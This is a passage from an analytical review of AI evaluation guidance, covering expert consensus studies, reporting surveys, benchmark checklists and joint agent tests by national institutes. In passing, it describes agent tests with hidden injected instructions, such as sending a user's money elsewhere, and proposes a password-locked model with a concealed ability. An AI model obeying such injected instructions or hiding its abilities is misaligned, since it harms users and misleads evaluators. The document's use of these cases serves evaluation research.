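|---|---|---|
| Design | Purpose, construct, metrics, statistics | 12 |
| Before execution | Registered plan, scoring rules, data splits, pilot | 8 |
| Execution | Logs, changes during the run, failure patterns | 3 |
| Lifecycle | Access to data, versions, maintenance | 3 |
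| Reporting and publication | Interpretation, comparisons, costs, replication | 6 |

The starting frameworks influence what a best-fit synthesis can produce. Here, the lifecycle stage mostly covers maintaining the evaluation, with items on versions and on criteria for repeating it. Monitoring the deployed system has no item of its own, although 39 of the 730 extracted items concerned it. An employer could work through all 32 items and still forget to check, a year later, which applicants its hiring tool rejects.

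Merging also didn't resolve contradictions. The reviewers deliberately preserved conflicting recommendations and left it to experts to decide between them.

### Drafting by an official network

Governments can merge guidance by negotiation. From the International Network's San Diego meeting, UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* records eight points on which the members agreed:

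- Evaluations need clear objectives.
- They should be transparent and, in principle, repeatable.
- Prompts and settings should suit the purpose, whether that is to measure a model's best performance or its typical performance.
- Even evaluators with few resources should check quality, for instance by reading transcripts.
- A report should describe each evaluation separately.
- Non-specialists should be able to understand the main findings.
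- Evaluators should estimate uncertainty and test under realistic conditions.
- They should consider different languages and cultures.

The discussions also left five questions open: whether evaluators should use risk models (theories of how a measured ability could lead to harm), what to prioritise on a limited budget, which information to share, how flexible report templates should be, and how to test whole systems.

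Evaluators are unlikely to oppose clear objectives or understandable findings. Questions remain open where a firm answer would disadvantage someone. For example, a strict template would make reports easier to compare but would suit some tests badly. The participants agreed that someone should evaluate systems, but they did not agree on how to do it.

The Network's later guide avoids some of these difficulties by not covering whole systems or the interpretation of results. It also leaves open whether cheaper versions of an evaluation that use less compute count as good practice, a question of particular interest to small evaluators. Groups that draft by consensus tend to postpone subjects when their members can't agree on a rule.

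A government guide has official backing that a team of academics can't provide. The Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Best practice for automated evaluation of large language models*, for example, is addressed to organisations that assess models for governments and businesses. The department says the guide's practices "can make results more reliable, repeatable and easier to interpret".

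### The 2026 Delphi study

In a Delphi study, organisers question experts in several rounds. The experts answer separately, see a summary of the group's answers, and can then change their own. The RAND Corporation developed the method in the 1950s, partly to keep the most senior or outspoken people from dominating a discussion.

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a Delphi study of 272 experts, shows how this works. In September 2025, the experts answered questions that included rating how vulnerable various groups are to risks from AI, and they could explain their ratings. In October, they received charts of everyone's ratings and the explanations, all without names, and could revise their answers.

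In a separate 2026 Delphi study, 121 participants in four groups gave their views on 32 evaluation practices. These seem to be the 32 items from the *Evaluation Cards* review, which the paper describes as already in use for a Delphi study. AI Evaluation Consensus probably organised the study. Its head of methodology is David Manheim, according to the Future of Life Institute Podcast's *Why AI Evaluations Are Broken and How to Fix Them*.

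The organisers used two thresholds for consensus, 50% and 70%. According to their summary, participants reached consensus on 27 of the 32 practices. The other five all seem to concern work evaluators do before running a test, including separating data into different sets. Participants also disagreed about how strictly to require pilot runs.

This pattern could be a coincidence. Twenty of the 32 items belong to the two stages before the run, so if five items had failed at random, the chance that all five came from those stages would be about 8%. Another plausible explanation is that requirements before a run take time and restrict what an evaluator can do later, while for most of the other items the evaluator only has to describe what happened. If so, the panel's preferences resemble those in the literature, where reporting gets the most attention.

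#### How much agreement counts as consensus

The number of practices that count as agreed depends on the threshold for consensus. *Guidance List for repOrting Bibliometric AnaLyses (GLOBAL)* (2026), which used a Delphi study to write a reporting guideline for research on publications, required 80% of responses to fall in the top three points of a nine-point scale, and notes that 75% is a common threshold. For some of its questions, the study of AI risks required at least 90% of responses to be within one point of the median on a five-point scale and more than 60% to equal the median.

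Suppose 121 people rate a practice from 1 (unnecessary) to 5 (essential). Forty choose 5, 34 choose 4, 25 choose 3, 14 choose 2 and eight choose 1. The median rating is 4, and if a rating of 4 or 5 counts as support, 74 people (61%) support the practice.

| Rule | Result |
|---|---|
| At least 50% support | Consensus |
| At least 70% support | No consensus |
| At least 80% support | No consensus |
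| At least 90% within a point of the median, over 60% on it | No consensus (82% and 28%) |

The same votes therefore count as consensus under one rule but not under the other three. In a panel of this size, a practice could pass the lower threshold with 61 votes but would need 85 to pass the higher one. A reader who wants to make one of the 27 practices compulsory should first check which threshold it passed.

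Adding the groups together can also hide a disagreement between them. Suppose only five of one group's 25 members support a practice, while 80 of the other 96 participants support it. Total support is 85 out of 121, or just over 70%, even though four-fifths of the first group oppose the practice. If only that group had to carry out the practice, its opposition would matter more than its size suggests. Reporting each group's vote separately would make the disagreement visible.

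### Where agreement on data splits ends

Agreement can weaken as advice becomes more specific, as it does for splitting data into separate sets. Hardly anyone defends choosing a prompt because it does best on a set of questions and then reporting its score on those questions as if they were new. NIST AI 800-2 covers this kind of tuning, and the Network goes further by recommending three separate sets with rule-of-thumb proportions.

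The Delphi panel did not reach consensus on data splits. The experts could agree that splits are valuable but disagree about how strictly to require them, so the lack of consensus doesn't mean they approve of tuning on the test set. A split is unnecessary with a fixed prompt, for instance, and uses up scarce data on a very small benchmark.

The wording may also have contributed. The item in *Evaluation Cards* is "Explain data partitioning, holdouts, and revision controls", and it has four parts:

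- Describe the pilot, tuning, evaluation and held-out sets, and the reasons for separating them.
- Explain how the sets balance features such as difficulty and subject.
- State the rules for revising items after a pilot.
- Explain how to protect and refresh the held-out items over time.

Someone who strongly supports the first part might consider the last one excessive for a test that a company will run only once. A single vote on all four parts doesn't let that person express both views.

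A narrower rule might have worked better, such as "if you choose prompts or settings by their scores, report the final score on items you did not use to choose them". This rule applies only to evaluators who tune prompts or settings, and it doesn't specify percentages. It is also close to the aim of the Network's advice.

### How clinical AI compares

Medicine has more experience with this kind of guidance, but it hasn't merged its documents either. In *Evaluation Frameworks for Clinical AI* (2026), López Medina, Oliveros-Navarro and colleagues searched six databases and a register of health reporting guidelines, with no limits on language. From 3,363 records, they identified 46 frameworks for evaluating or reporting on clinical AI. Their scoping review maps these frameworks without formally assessing their quality.

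Most of the frameworks are reporting guidelines, and 88% are meant for research rather than clinical practice. About 32% include technical measures, such as how well a tool distinguishes sick patients from healthy ones. Only 16% include clinical indicators such as calibration, or whether predicted risks match how often the disease occurs.

Suppose a tool estimates every patient's risk of sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, at twice the true figure. It still ranks the patients correctly, so a measure based on ranking won't reveal the fault. But if doctors treat everyone with an estimated risk above 20%, they will treat many patients whose true risk is only slightly above 10%. The tool would therefore pass under a framework that requires only a ranking measure.

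Only 11% of the frameworks, apparently five out of 44, met the reviewers' standard for methodological rigour, which included validation that matched the intended use. The reviewers seem to have calculated their percentages from slightly different totals, perhaps because some frameworks lacked the relevant information. When they scored the frameworks against ten ethical principles from UNESCO, the UN's education, science and culture agency, five frameworks scored at least 80% and four scored below 10%. Transparency and explainability appeared in 70% of the frameworks, but human oversight appeared in only 24%.

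The two reviews used different methods, so their percentages aren't directly comparable. Still, both found a great deal of attention to transparency and much less to what happens once a system is in use. This makes it less likely that the imbalance in the AI literature comes only from the literature being new or from how the first review selected papers.

Medicine's documents also show an alternative to a single merged list. Researchers have adapted separate reporting guidelines to AI for different types of study: TRIPOD+AI for prediction models, CONSORT-AI for randomised trials and STARD-AI for studies of diagnostic accuracy. Someone who reports a trial can use the list for trials and ignore the others. AI evaluation could likewise have one list for automated benchmarks, another for tests of agents and another for trials with users. Conditions like "if you tune your prompts" would then cause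 less trouble. But people would have to find the right list, and López Medina and colleagues report that researchers and health systems already have difficulty with this.

### Does agreement show that a practice works?

The Delphi result shows that experts agree on 27 practices, but it doesn't show that the practices work. *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (2025) treats evidence and consensus as separate requirements for good policy. It defines rigorous evidence as information from methods that are transparent, replicable and sound, and scientific consensus as general agreement among the experts in a field. Experts often agree because the evidence is good, but they can also agree before anyone has collected evidence.

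Medicine has well-known examples of this. In the 1980s, many doctors gave heart attack patients drugs to suppress irregular heartbeats, because patients with irregular heartbeats were more likely to die. The reasoning was sensible, and the drugs did suppress the irregular beats. A Delphi panel of cardiologists might well have endorsed them at the time, but in 1989 a randomised trial found that two of the drugs increased the death rate.

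People who agree to rate 32 evaluation practices probably care more about evaluation than most people who would have to carry them out. Rejected applicants and recruiters would bring different concerns from technical experts, and only one of the 52 papers in the review was written for users. A broader panel might have voted differently and added practices, for instance on how to tell applicants that software ranked them.

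Participants may also share an interest in reporting requirements that is unrelated to whether those requirements improve tests. The companies whose role in evaluation Abdu and Jacobs criticise may prefer having to disclose their methods over having to meet a minimum score that could block a product. Professional evaluators benefit from longer checklists because they create work, and academics benefit from access to other people's data. These interests don't make the practices wrong, but they make agreement between the groups less informative than it looks.

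Experts who have read the same papers don't provide independent opinions either. If the opinions of 121 people have an average correlation of 0.1, the formula for grouped test items gives a factor of 1 + 120 × 0.1 = 13, so the panel is about as informative as 121 / 13 ≈ 9 independent people. The real correlation is unknown but unlikely to be zero, because the practices came from a literature that many participants will have read or written. Carro and colleagues include recommendations in their framework because the field broadly accepts them. That is reasonable for describing the field, but if panels then draw on such frameworks, a mistaken practice could keep gaining support just because it is familiar.

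The advantages of some practices, such as comparing two models on the same items and keeping tuning data separate from test data, follow largely from statistics, so these practices don't need a vote or a trial to support them. Yet voters didn't reach consensus on data splits, though they agreed on vaguer items. The number of votes for a practice is therefore a poor guide to the strength of the argument for it.

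Outcome evidence matters more for practices whose benefits depend on how people behave. For example, listing the stakeholders in a report could lead evaluators to consult those people and improve the test, or it could add a paragraph that nobody reads. A panel's opinion can't show which happens more often.

A defender of the Delphi list could reply that it is only a minimum standard. Evaluators would either follow each practice or explain why they had not, so an unsuitable practice would require no more than a sentence of explanation. On this view, expert agreement is enough to justify the list, because its practices are not presented as improving every test. *Evaluation Cards* is even more permissive, treating a report with blank fields as still useful.

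This is a good defence of the items that take little effort, such as stating who built the evaluation. It is weaker for those that take a lot of work. A replication package can take weeks to prepare, and if buyers or regulators treat every explained omission as a fault, evaluators will come under pressure to prepare one whether or not it helps. An evaluator with little money may also treat the list as all they need to do, rather than as a minimum. If the final list leaves out splitting the data, that evaluator would have no reason to do it or to explain why they didn't.

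How useful the explanations are depends on whether readers can judge them. "We did not split the data because we used the published prompt and changed nothing" is a good reason that readers can check against the logs. "We did not split the data because of limited resources" could be true of almost any evaluator, and it doesn't rule out that tuning inflated the score.

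## Whether the guidance is followed and whether it helps

Much of the guidance tells evaluators to compare an LLM judge with people before relying on its scores. An evaluator may do this without reporting it, or may report a check that involved only looking briefly at five answers. Even a careful check may leave the score unchanged. So reports can't show what evaluators do, and neither what they report nor what they do shows whether tests become more accurate or decisions improve. There is a fair amount of evidence on reporting, a little on practice and very little on results.

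### What public results leave out

*Evaluation Cards* presents the largest survey of reporting, made by running its tool on the public record as of 4 June 2026. The survey covered 101,955 results from 30 organisations, for 5,816 models and 635 benchmarks.

| Finding | Basis | Figure |
|---|---|---|
| Results that lack at least one basic setting | 50,461 combinations of model, benchmark and metric | 96.5% |
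| Median documentation of a benchmark | 635 benchmarks, 28 fields each | 10.7% |
| Results from one party only | 49,865 pairs of model and benchmark | 98.2% |
| Organisations' scores more than 5% of the scale apart | 181 groups with scores from several organisations | 51.9% |

The first figure is the share of results that trigger the tool's reproducibility warning. The maximum answer length is missing from 95.6% of the combinations and the temperature from 93.9%. No agent result includes the evaluation plan or the run limits. For 180 pairs that both the developer and an outsider reported, the outsiders filled in 16.6% of the basic settings and the developers filled in none.

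The tool checks only the records it has collected, many of them from leaderboards. If an evaluator published the temperature on a separate page that the software didn't read, the survey counts it as missing. Some reasoning models don't let users set a temperature. The true share of results with unpublished settings is therefore probably below 96.5%, though someone who relies on the same leaderboards still can't repeat the tests.

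The documentation figure of 10.7%, equivalent to three full fields out of 28, is weak evidence of how well benchmark makers document their work. The tool relies on automatically compiled descriptions called cards, and only 211 of the 635 benchmarks had one. Among the benchmarks with results for GPT-5, those with a card scored 93% for documentation and the others 11%. The median benchmark has no card, so the figure mostly reflects how many benchmarks the card-making software has yet to process.

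Despite the third figure, some important models are double-checked. Nineteen organisations had reported results for GPT-5, and 166 of the 401 models with MMLU-Pro scores had them from at least two. Many of the other models in the survey are probably variants that few people would pay to test again. Developers were the only source for 15.1% of results on agent benchmarks, compared with 0.8% on safety benchmarks. This is more worrying than the third figure because agents' scores depend heavily on the set-up.

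In 94 of the 181 groups (51.9%), scores were more than 5% of the scale apart. The survey also reports such a gap in only 7.2% of the pairs with several reporting parties (about 65 of roughly 900), but many of those pairs presumably had no metric in common to compare. On MMLU-Pro, the tool flagged only six of the 166 models with several sources. None of these figures is a good estimate of how often a second test of a randomly chosen result would disagree with the first.

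The 5% threshold is the same whatever the size of the test, so chance alone can also produce such gaps. Suppose every organisation uses the same settings on a 100-item benchmark, and scores vary from run to run with a standard error of 2 points. Two organisations' scores will differ by more than 5 points about 8% of the time. With five organisations, the gap between the highest and lowest scores will exceed 5 points about 39% of the time. Some of the 94 disagreements are therefore probably due to chance, but the survey doesn't show how many.

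### Benchmarks and model reports scored against checklists

Two years earlier, in *BetterBench*, Reuel, Hardy and colleagues (2024) had assessed benchmarks by hand. They interviewed more than 20 policymakers, developers, users and researchers, drew up 46 criteria, and applied them to 24 benchmarks. At least two reviewers scored each benchmark. A benchmark got 15 points for fully meeting a criterion, 10 for partly meeting it, 5 for mentioning it without meeting it, and 0 otherwise. The researchers considered an average of 10 reasonably good.

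The benchmarks averaged 10.8 for design, 10.1 for documentation and 9.6 for maintenance, but only 6.2 for implementation. Seventeen of the 24 had no easy-to-run script for reproducing their published results, and four more had a script for only some of those results. The makers of 14 had neither tested a model more than once nor reported any uncertainty. MMLU, one of the most widely used benchmarks, had the lowest overall score at 5.5, while GPQA scored 11.0. AI companies had been publishing results on both without mentioning the difference in quality.

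These findings are more reliable than the later survey's 10.7% figure because people read each benchmark's papers and code. But the reviewers chose popular benchmarks and did not judge construct validity, which they thought would require experts in each field.

Researchers have also scored AI companies' own reports. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) found that three reports from spring 2025 fell well short of STREAM, the reporting standard for chemical and biological tests. The table gives the best-documented test in each report.

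| Model report | Criteria at least partly met |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's o3 | 11 of 20 |
| Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 | 11 of 23 |
| Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro | 5 of 19 |

The companies omitted different things. Google gave confidence intervals for a virology test but no human scores, while the other two gave human scores but no labelled intervals. Sixteen of the 23 criteria were partly met by at least one report, so each company could improve by copying the others. None of the reports included an example question, a full account of elicitation, or a concrete statement of which results would have changed the company's conclusion.

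All three reports came out before STREAM appeared in August 2025, so these scores are a baseline and don't show whether companies follow STREAM. The three scorers had helped write STREAM, although they gave each company a chance to object. Their sample probably makes the industry look better than it is, because they chose unusually detailed reports and some other companies had published too little to score.

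Broader indexes offer weaker evidence about testing because they also cover subjects such as training data. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) gave 13 companies an average of 41 out of 100, down 17 points in a year. Some of that fall came from stricter indicators and the addition of new companies. The share of companies that agreed to submit a report also fell, from 74% to 30%. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (July 2026) found that five leading companies had published fuller safety frameworks, but that these sometimes lacked numerical thresholds and genuinely independent audits.

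Even a detailed series of reports may not show whether a company's models are getting safer. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 August Update* warns against comparing its scores directly with those in most earlier reports, because the company's policies, graders and datasets change. OpenAI retests some previous models for comparison, which is a good solution but only for the models it chooses.

### What evaluators do in practice

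Direct evidence of evaluators' practice is scarce. Li, Tang and colleagues (2026) interviewed five developers of safety benchmarks between November 2025 and January 2026 for *Between Rigor and Reality*. All five acknowledged that a safety benchmark can become less valid over time, for example because new drugs lead to new kinds of bad medical advice or because online communities find new ways around safeguards. But only one regularly updated his benchmark. He gave each dataset an estimated expiry date because he expected model developers to train on any prompt he published.

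The other four developers had not updated their benchmarks and had no plans to. They lacked time, money or new data. One had intended to maintain his benchmark but never found out whether anyone was using it. These developers knew what they ought to do but had little reason to do it. Another checklist would not have helped them much, but funding for maintenance or a message from a company that relied on the benchmark might have.

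The interviewees who worked in industry evaluated their companies' systems with red-teaming, user logs and feedback rather than published benchmarks, and they kept adapting their tests. This approach may suit a deployed product better than a fixed public test would. But companies rarely publish these evaluations, so outsiders can't tell whether a company tests more or less carefully than its reports suggest.

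Evaluators often have to report how well human annotators agree, and the interviews also show how this sensible recommendation can distort a test. One developer held training sessions and several rounds of annotation because even clinical psychiatrists disagreed about what counts as harm. Another thought that a benchmark should preserve disagreement, since stereotypes differ between societies. Li and colleagues cite a review of 210 safety benchmarks whose makers often excluded borderline cases by setting a minimum level of agreement. This raises the reported agreement but removes some of the cases that will be hardest for a deployed system.

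The study can explain why developers neglect a benchmark, but it can't show how many do, because it had only five participants, most of them from the researchers' own networks.

SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit that works as an outside evaluator, says it keeps some tasks entirely private and regularly compares models' scores on them with scores on its other tasks. It reports only summary statistics so that developers can't optimise for particular tasks, but this also prevents readers from making the item-by-item comparisons that Miller recommends. Time can also be a constraint. SecureBio had access to pre-release versions of GPT-5.5 for one week in April 2026, which may be enough to run tests it had already prepared but leaves little time to improve the elicitation and repeat them.

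### Joint tests by national institutes

Some of the best evidence on whether particular practices matter comes from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Its members have published three joint testing exercises, according to *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026). The third was mainly about methods for testing agents. *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes its two parts.

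#### Fraud and leaks of sensitive information

In the first part, Singapore's institute ran two models as agents on 156 tasks in each of nine languages. Some tasks were malicious, and others were harmless but contained hidden instructions, for example to send the user's money to someone else. Staff from the national institutes and two LLM judges decided whether each agent had behaved safely.

Depending on the language, one judge disagreed with the people on 15% to 36% of tasks and the other on 23% to 41%. The judges were usually more lenient. Some passed an agent that had begun a malicious task and then stopped to ask a question, which the people counted as partial compliance.

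Errors on this scale can change a conclusion. If people passed 36 of the 156 attempts (23%, the weaker agent's average), a judge that wrongly passed 25 of the others and wrongly failed 6 would disagree with them on only 20% of attempts, but its pass rate would be 35%. This is good evidence for checking judges against people. But the judges' errors can't explain all of the disagreement, because the annotators also disagreed with one another, for example on whether an agent may send personal data to a doctor without anonymising it.

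The exercise also revealed faults in the test. A simulated GitHub search tool didn't support GitHub's usual syntax, and some translators changed a name in a task but not in the tool the task used. In English, agents failed to complete about 30% of the harmless tasks. Some of these failures counted against an agent's safety score, so the score partly measured competence. Seah and colleagues recommend separate pass rates for each kind of task, and warn against drawing conclusions from small differences because each result came from a single run.

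#### Cybersecurity

In the second part, Britain, the EU and Australia tested two open models on Cybench and on InterCode, a set of 79 easier security tasks. They made ten attempts at each task and changed one setting at a time.

| What they changed | Effect on success |
|---|---|
| Benchmark | The largest effect by far |
| Temperature | Higher values hurt one model but not the other |
| Wording of the agent's prompt | No significant effect |
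| Access to one of the tools | No significant effect |
| Token limit, from 2.5 to 5 million | Negligible for the model that often reached it |

The large effect of the benchmark supports the advice to settle the objective and choose the test before considering settings. The temperature result shows why an unreported setting is a problem even if the omission is often harmless. A reader who doesn't know the temperature can't tell which of the two models a new one resembles.

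In the token experiment, doubling one model's budget on Cybench made almost no difference, even though the model had reached its limit in about 81% of its failed attempts. It had been using its tokens unproductively, but an evaluator who only read the logs might have blamed the budget. This may not apply to stronger agents, for which UK AISI has found that higher limits do change the results.

The evidence also clearly supports repeated runs. On InterCode, the two models had mixed results over ten attempts on 49% and 57% of the tasks, so the result of a single attempt would have depended partly on luck for about half the benchmark. The uncertainty in the success rate fell over the first five attempts and then levelled off, which suggests five would have been enough here.

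#### How independent the exercises were

The institutes agreed on their methods and shared the work, so the exercises don't show whether separate teams that follow the same guide get the same result. According to Adan and colleagues, the institutes that led each exercise also ran the models. Kenya's institute went from annotating results to writing new fraud tasks, but there is no record of it running a model. The same study found a similar pattern across 12 African evaluation projects. Local researchers often supplied data, languages and tasks, while outside institutions controlled the computing and the evaluation framework. An institute without that control can improve a test but can't easily repeat it to check someone else's conclusion.

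### Second tests that changed a result

Repeating a test with a better method can reverse its conclusion. In OpenAI's report on o3, both o3 and the older o1 scored 59% on a virology test in which the model had to pick one correct answer, which suggested that o3 had made no progress. SecureBio, which created the test, later ran both models in its recommended format, which requires the model to identify every correct answer. o3 then scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. Reed and colleagues suggest that the easier format may have been saturated. The questions had also changed slightly, but the case is still strong evidence that the answer format matters. It does not show that OpenAI ignored good advice, because SecureBio's recommendation came out after OpenAI's report.

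Missing comparisons can be just as misleading. Google's report compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with earlier Gemini models. Reed and colleagues added published expert scores and found that the model beat the experts on three of six tests, although the experts had taken a harder version of one of the tests. A reader worried about biological weapons would want to know that.

Audits of agent benchmarks have found errors too, including a scoring fault that raised results on CVE-Bench by 32.5 points. These cases show that the recommended checks can find serious errors, but not how often they do, because researchers are more likely to publish a check that changed a score than one that didn't.

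There seems to be no study that compares evaluators who followed a guide with similar evaluators who didn't. Researchers could run one by giving 20 teams the same password-locked model, whose hidden ability the researchers already know, and giving the guide to ten teams chosen at random. If those ten teams estimated the ability more accurately than the other ten, the guide would have helped.

There is even less evidence about decisions. IDinsight's *How AI evaluation works in practice* reports that people running AI projects look for enough clarity to decide whether to continue, adapt or pause. This suggests that evaluations influence decisions, but it doesn't show that better evaluations improve them. To establish that for hiring tools, researchers would have to find out whether employers who tested their tools more carefully ended up with better staff or fairer shortlists.

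### What small evaluators should do first

There is so little evidence on which practices help most that an evaluator with a small budget can't just pick the proven ones. According to UK AISI's summary, France's AI evaluation institute, INESIA, advises evaluators to first establish what decision the work will inform, who will make it, and which results would change the next step. They should then run a light test, go deeper only if the results give them a reason to, and state the test's limitations.

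Suppose the employer has a week to decide whether to try the hiring tool. If it has already signed the contract and will use the tool regardless, testing whether to buy it is a waste of money, and the employer would do better to test for faults it can still fix, such as scrambled CVs. If it is free to refuse, it can start with 20 strong applications from last year, mixed in with weaker ones from the same vacancies. If the tool finds only eight of the 20, the employer can stop testing, because a tool with a true recall of 75% would do that badly less than once in 1,000 tries.

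If the tool finds 15, the employer learns much less, because the 95% interval runs from 53% to 89% and the tool may be anything from poor to very good. This result justifies a larger test but not a purchase. The employer should say in its report that a light test is better at ruling out bad tools than at approving good ones.

Early on, the employer should also record the version of the tool, save the outputs, keep the final test items out of any tuning, and read some successes and failures by hand. If it uses an LLM judge, it should have people grade a sample. These steps take little effort, and a mistake in one could invalidate everything else. A randomised trial or a complete replication package can wait until the decision is important enough to justify the expense.

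Some evaluators can't afford even the larger test. Adan and colleagues cite a United Nations estimate that only 5% of Africa's AI talent has adequate computing resources. Models also tend to cost more to use in languages with little training data. Providers charge in US dollars, so a fall in the local currency can make a planned test unaffordable. Free credits from an AI company help, but the company can withdraw them, which may make an evaluator reluctant to publish criticism.

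### Better forms without better tests

There is more evidence about reporting than about anything else because reports are easiest to count. If buyers and regulators reward high scores on checklists, companies may put their effort into filling out the forms. *Audit Cards* (2025) notes that companies in many industries have strong incentives to game audits and influence how auditors report them.

This could happen with BetterBench, which gives its 14 design criteria equal weight. A benchmark that does not define what it measures, explain how its tasks measure it, justify its metric or validate its automatic scoring could score zero on four criteria. With the full 15 points on each of the other ten, it would still average 10.7 (150/14) and count as reasonably well designed. Reuel and colleagues acknowledge that developers could game the score this way, but reply that a benchmark that meets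 only the easy criteria is still better than one that meets none.

If two benchmarks are otherwise the same, the one that meets more criteria is better. But meeting more criteria is less reassuring if a team with one spare week spends it on the easy ones instead of validating the benchmark's scoring. Weighting the criteria differently would help. *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025), a scorecard for model documentation, gives 25% of its marks to safety evaluation and only 5% to technical implementation and sustainability. However, a company can still earn marks for describing a poor safety test at length.

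A buyer can make it harder for a vendor to falsely claim it followed a practice by asking for evidence the practice would produce, instead of a statement that it took place. A vendor that compared its LLM judge with people will have the graded answers, including some on which the judge and the people disagreed. A vendor that ran a pilot should be able to name something it changed afterwards. This evidence is harder to invent than a ticked box, and the buyer can check some of it.
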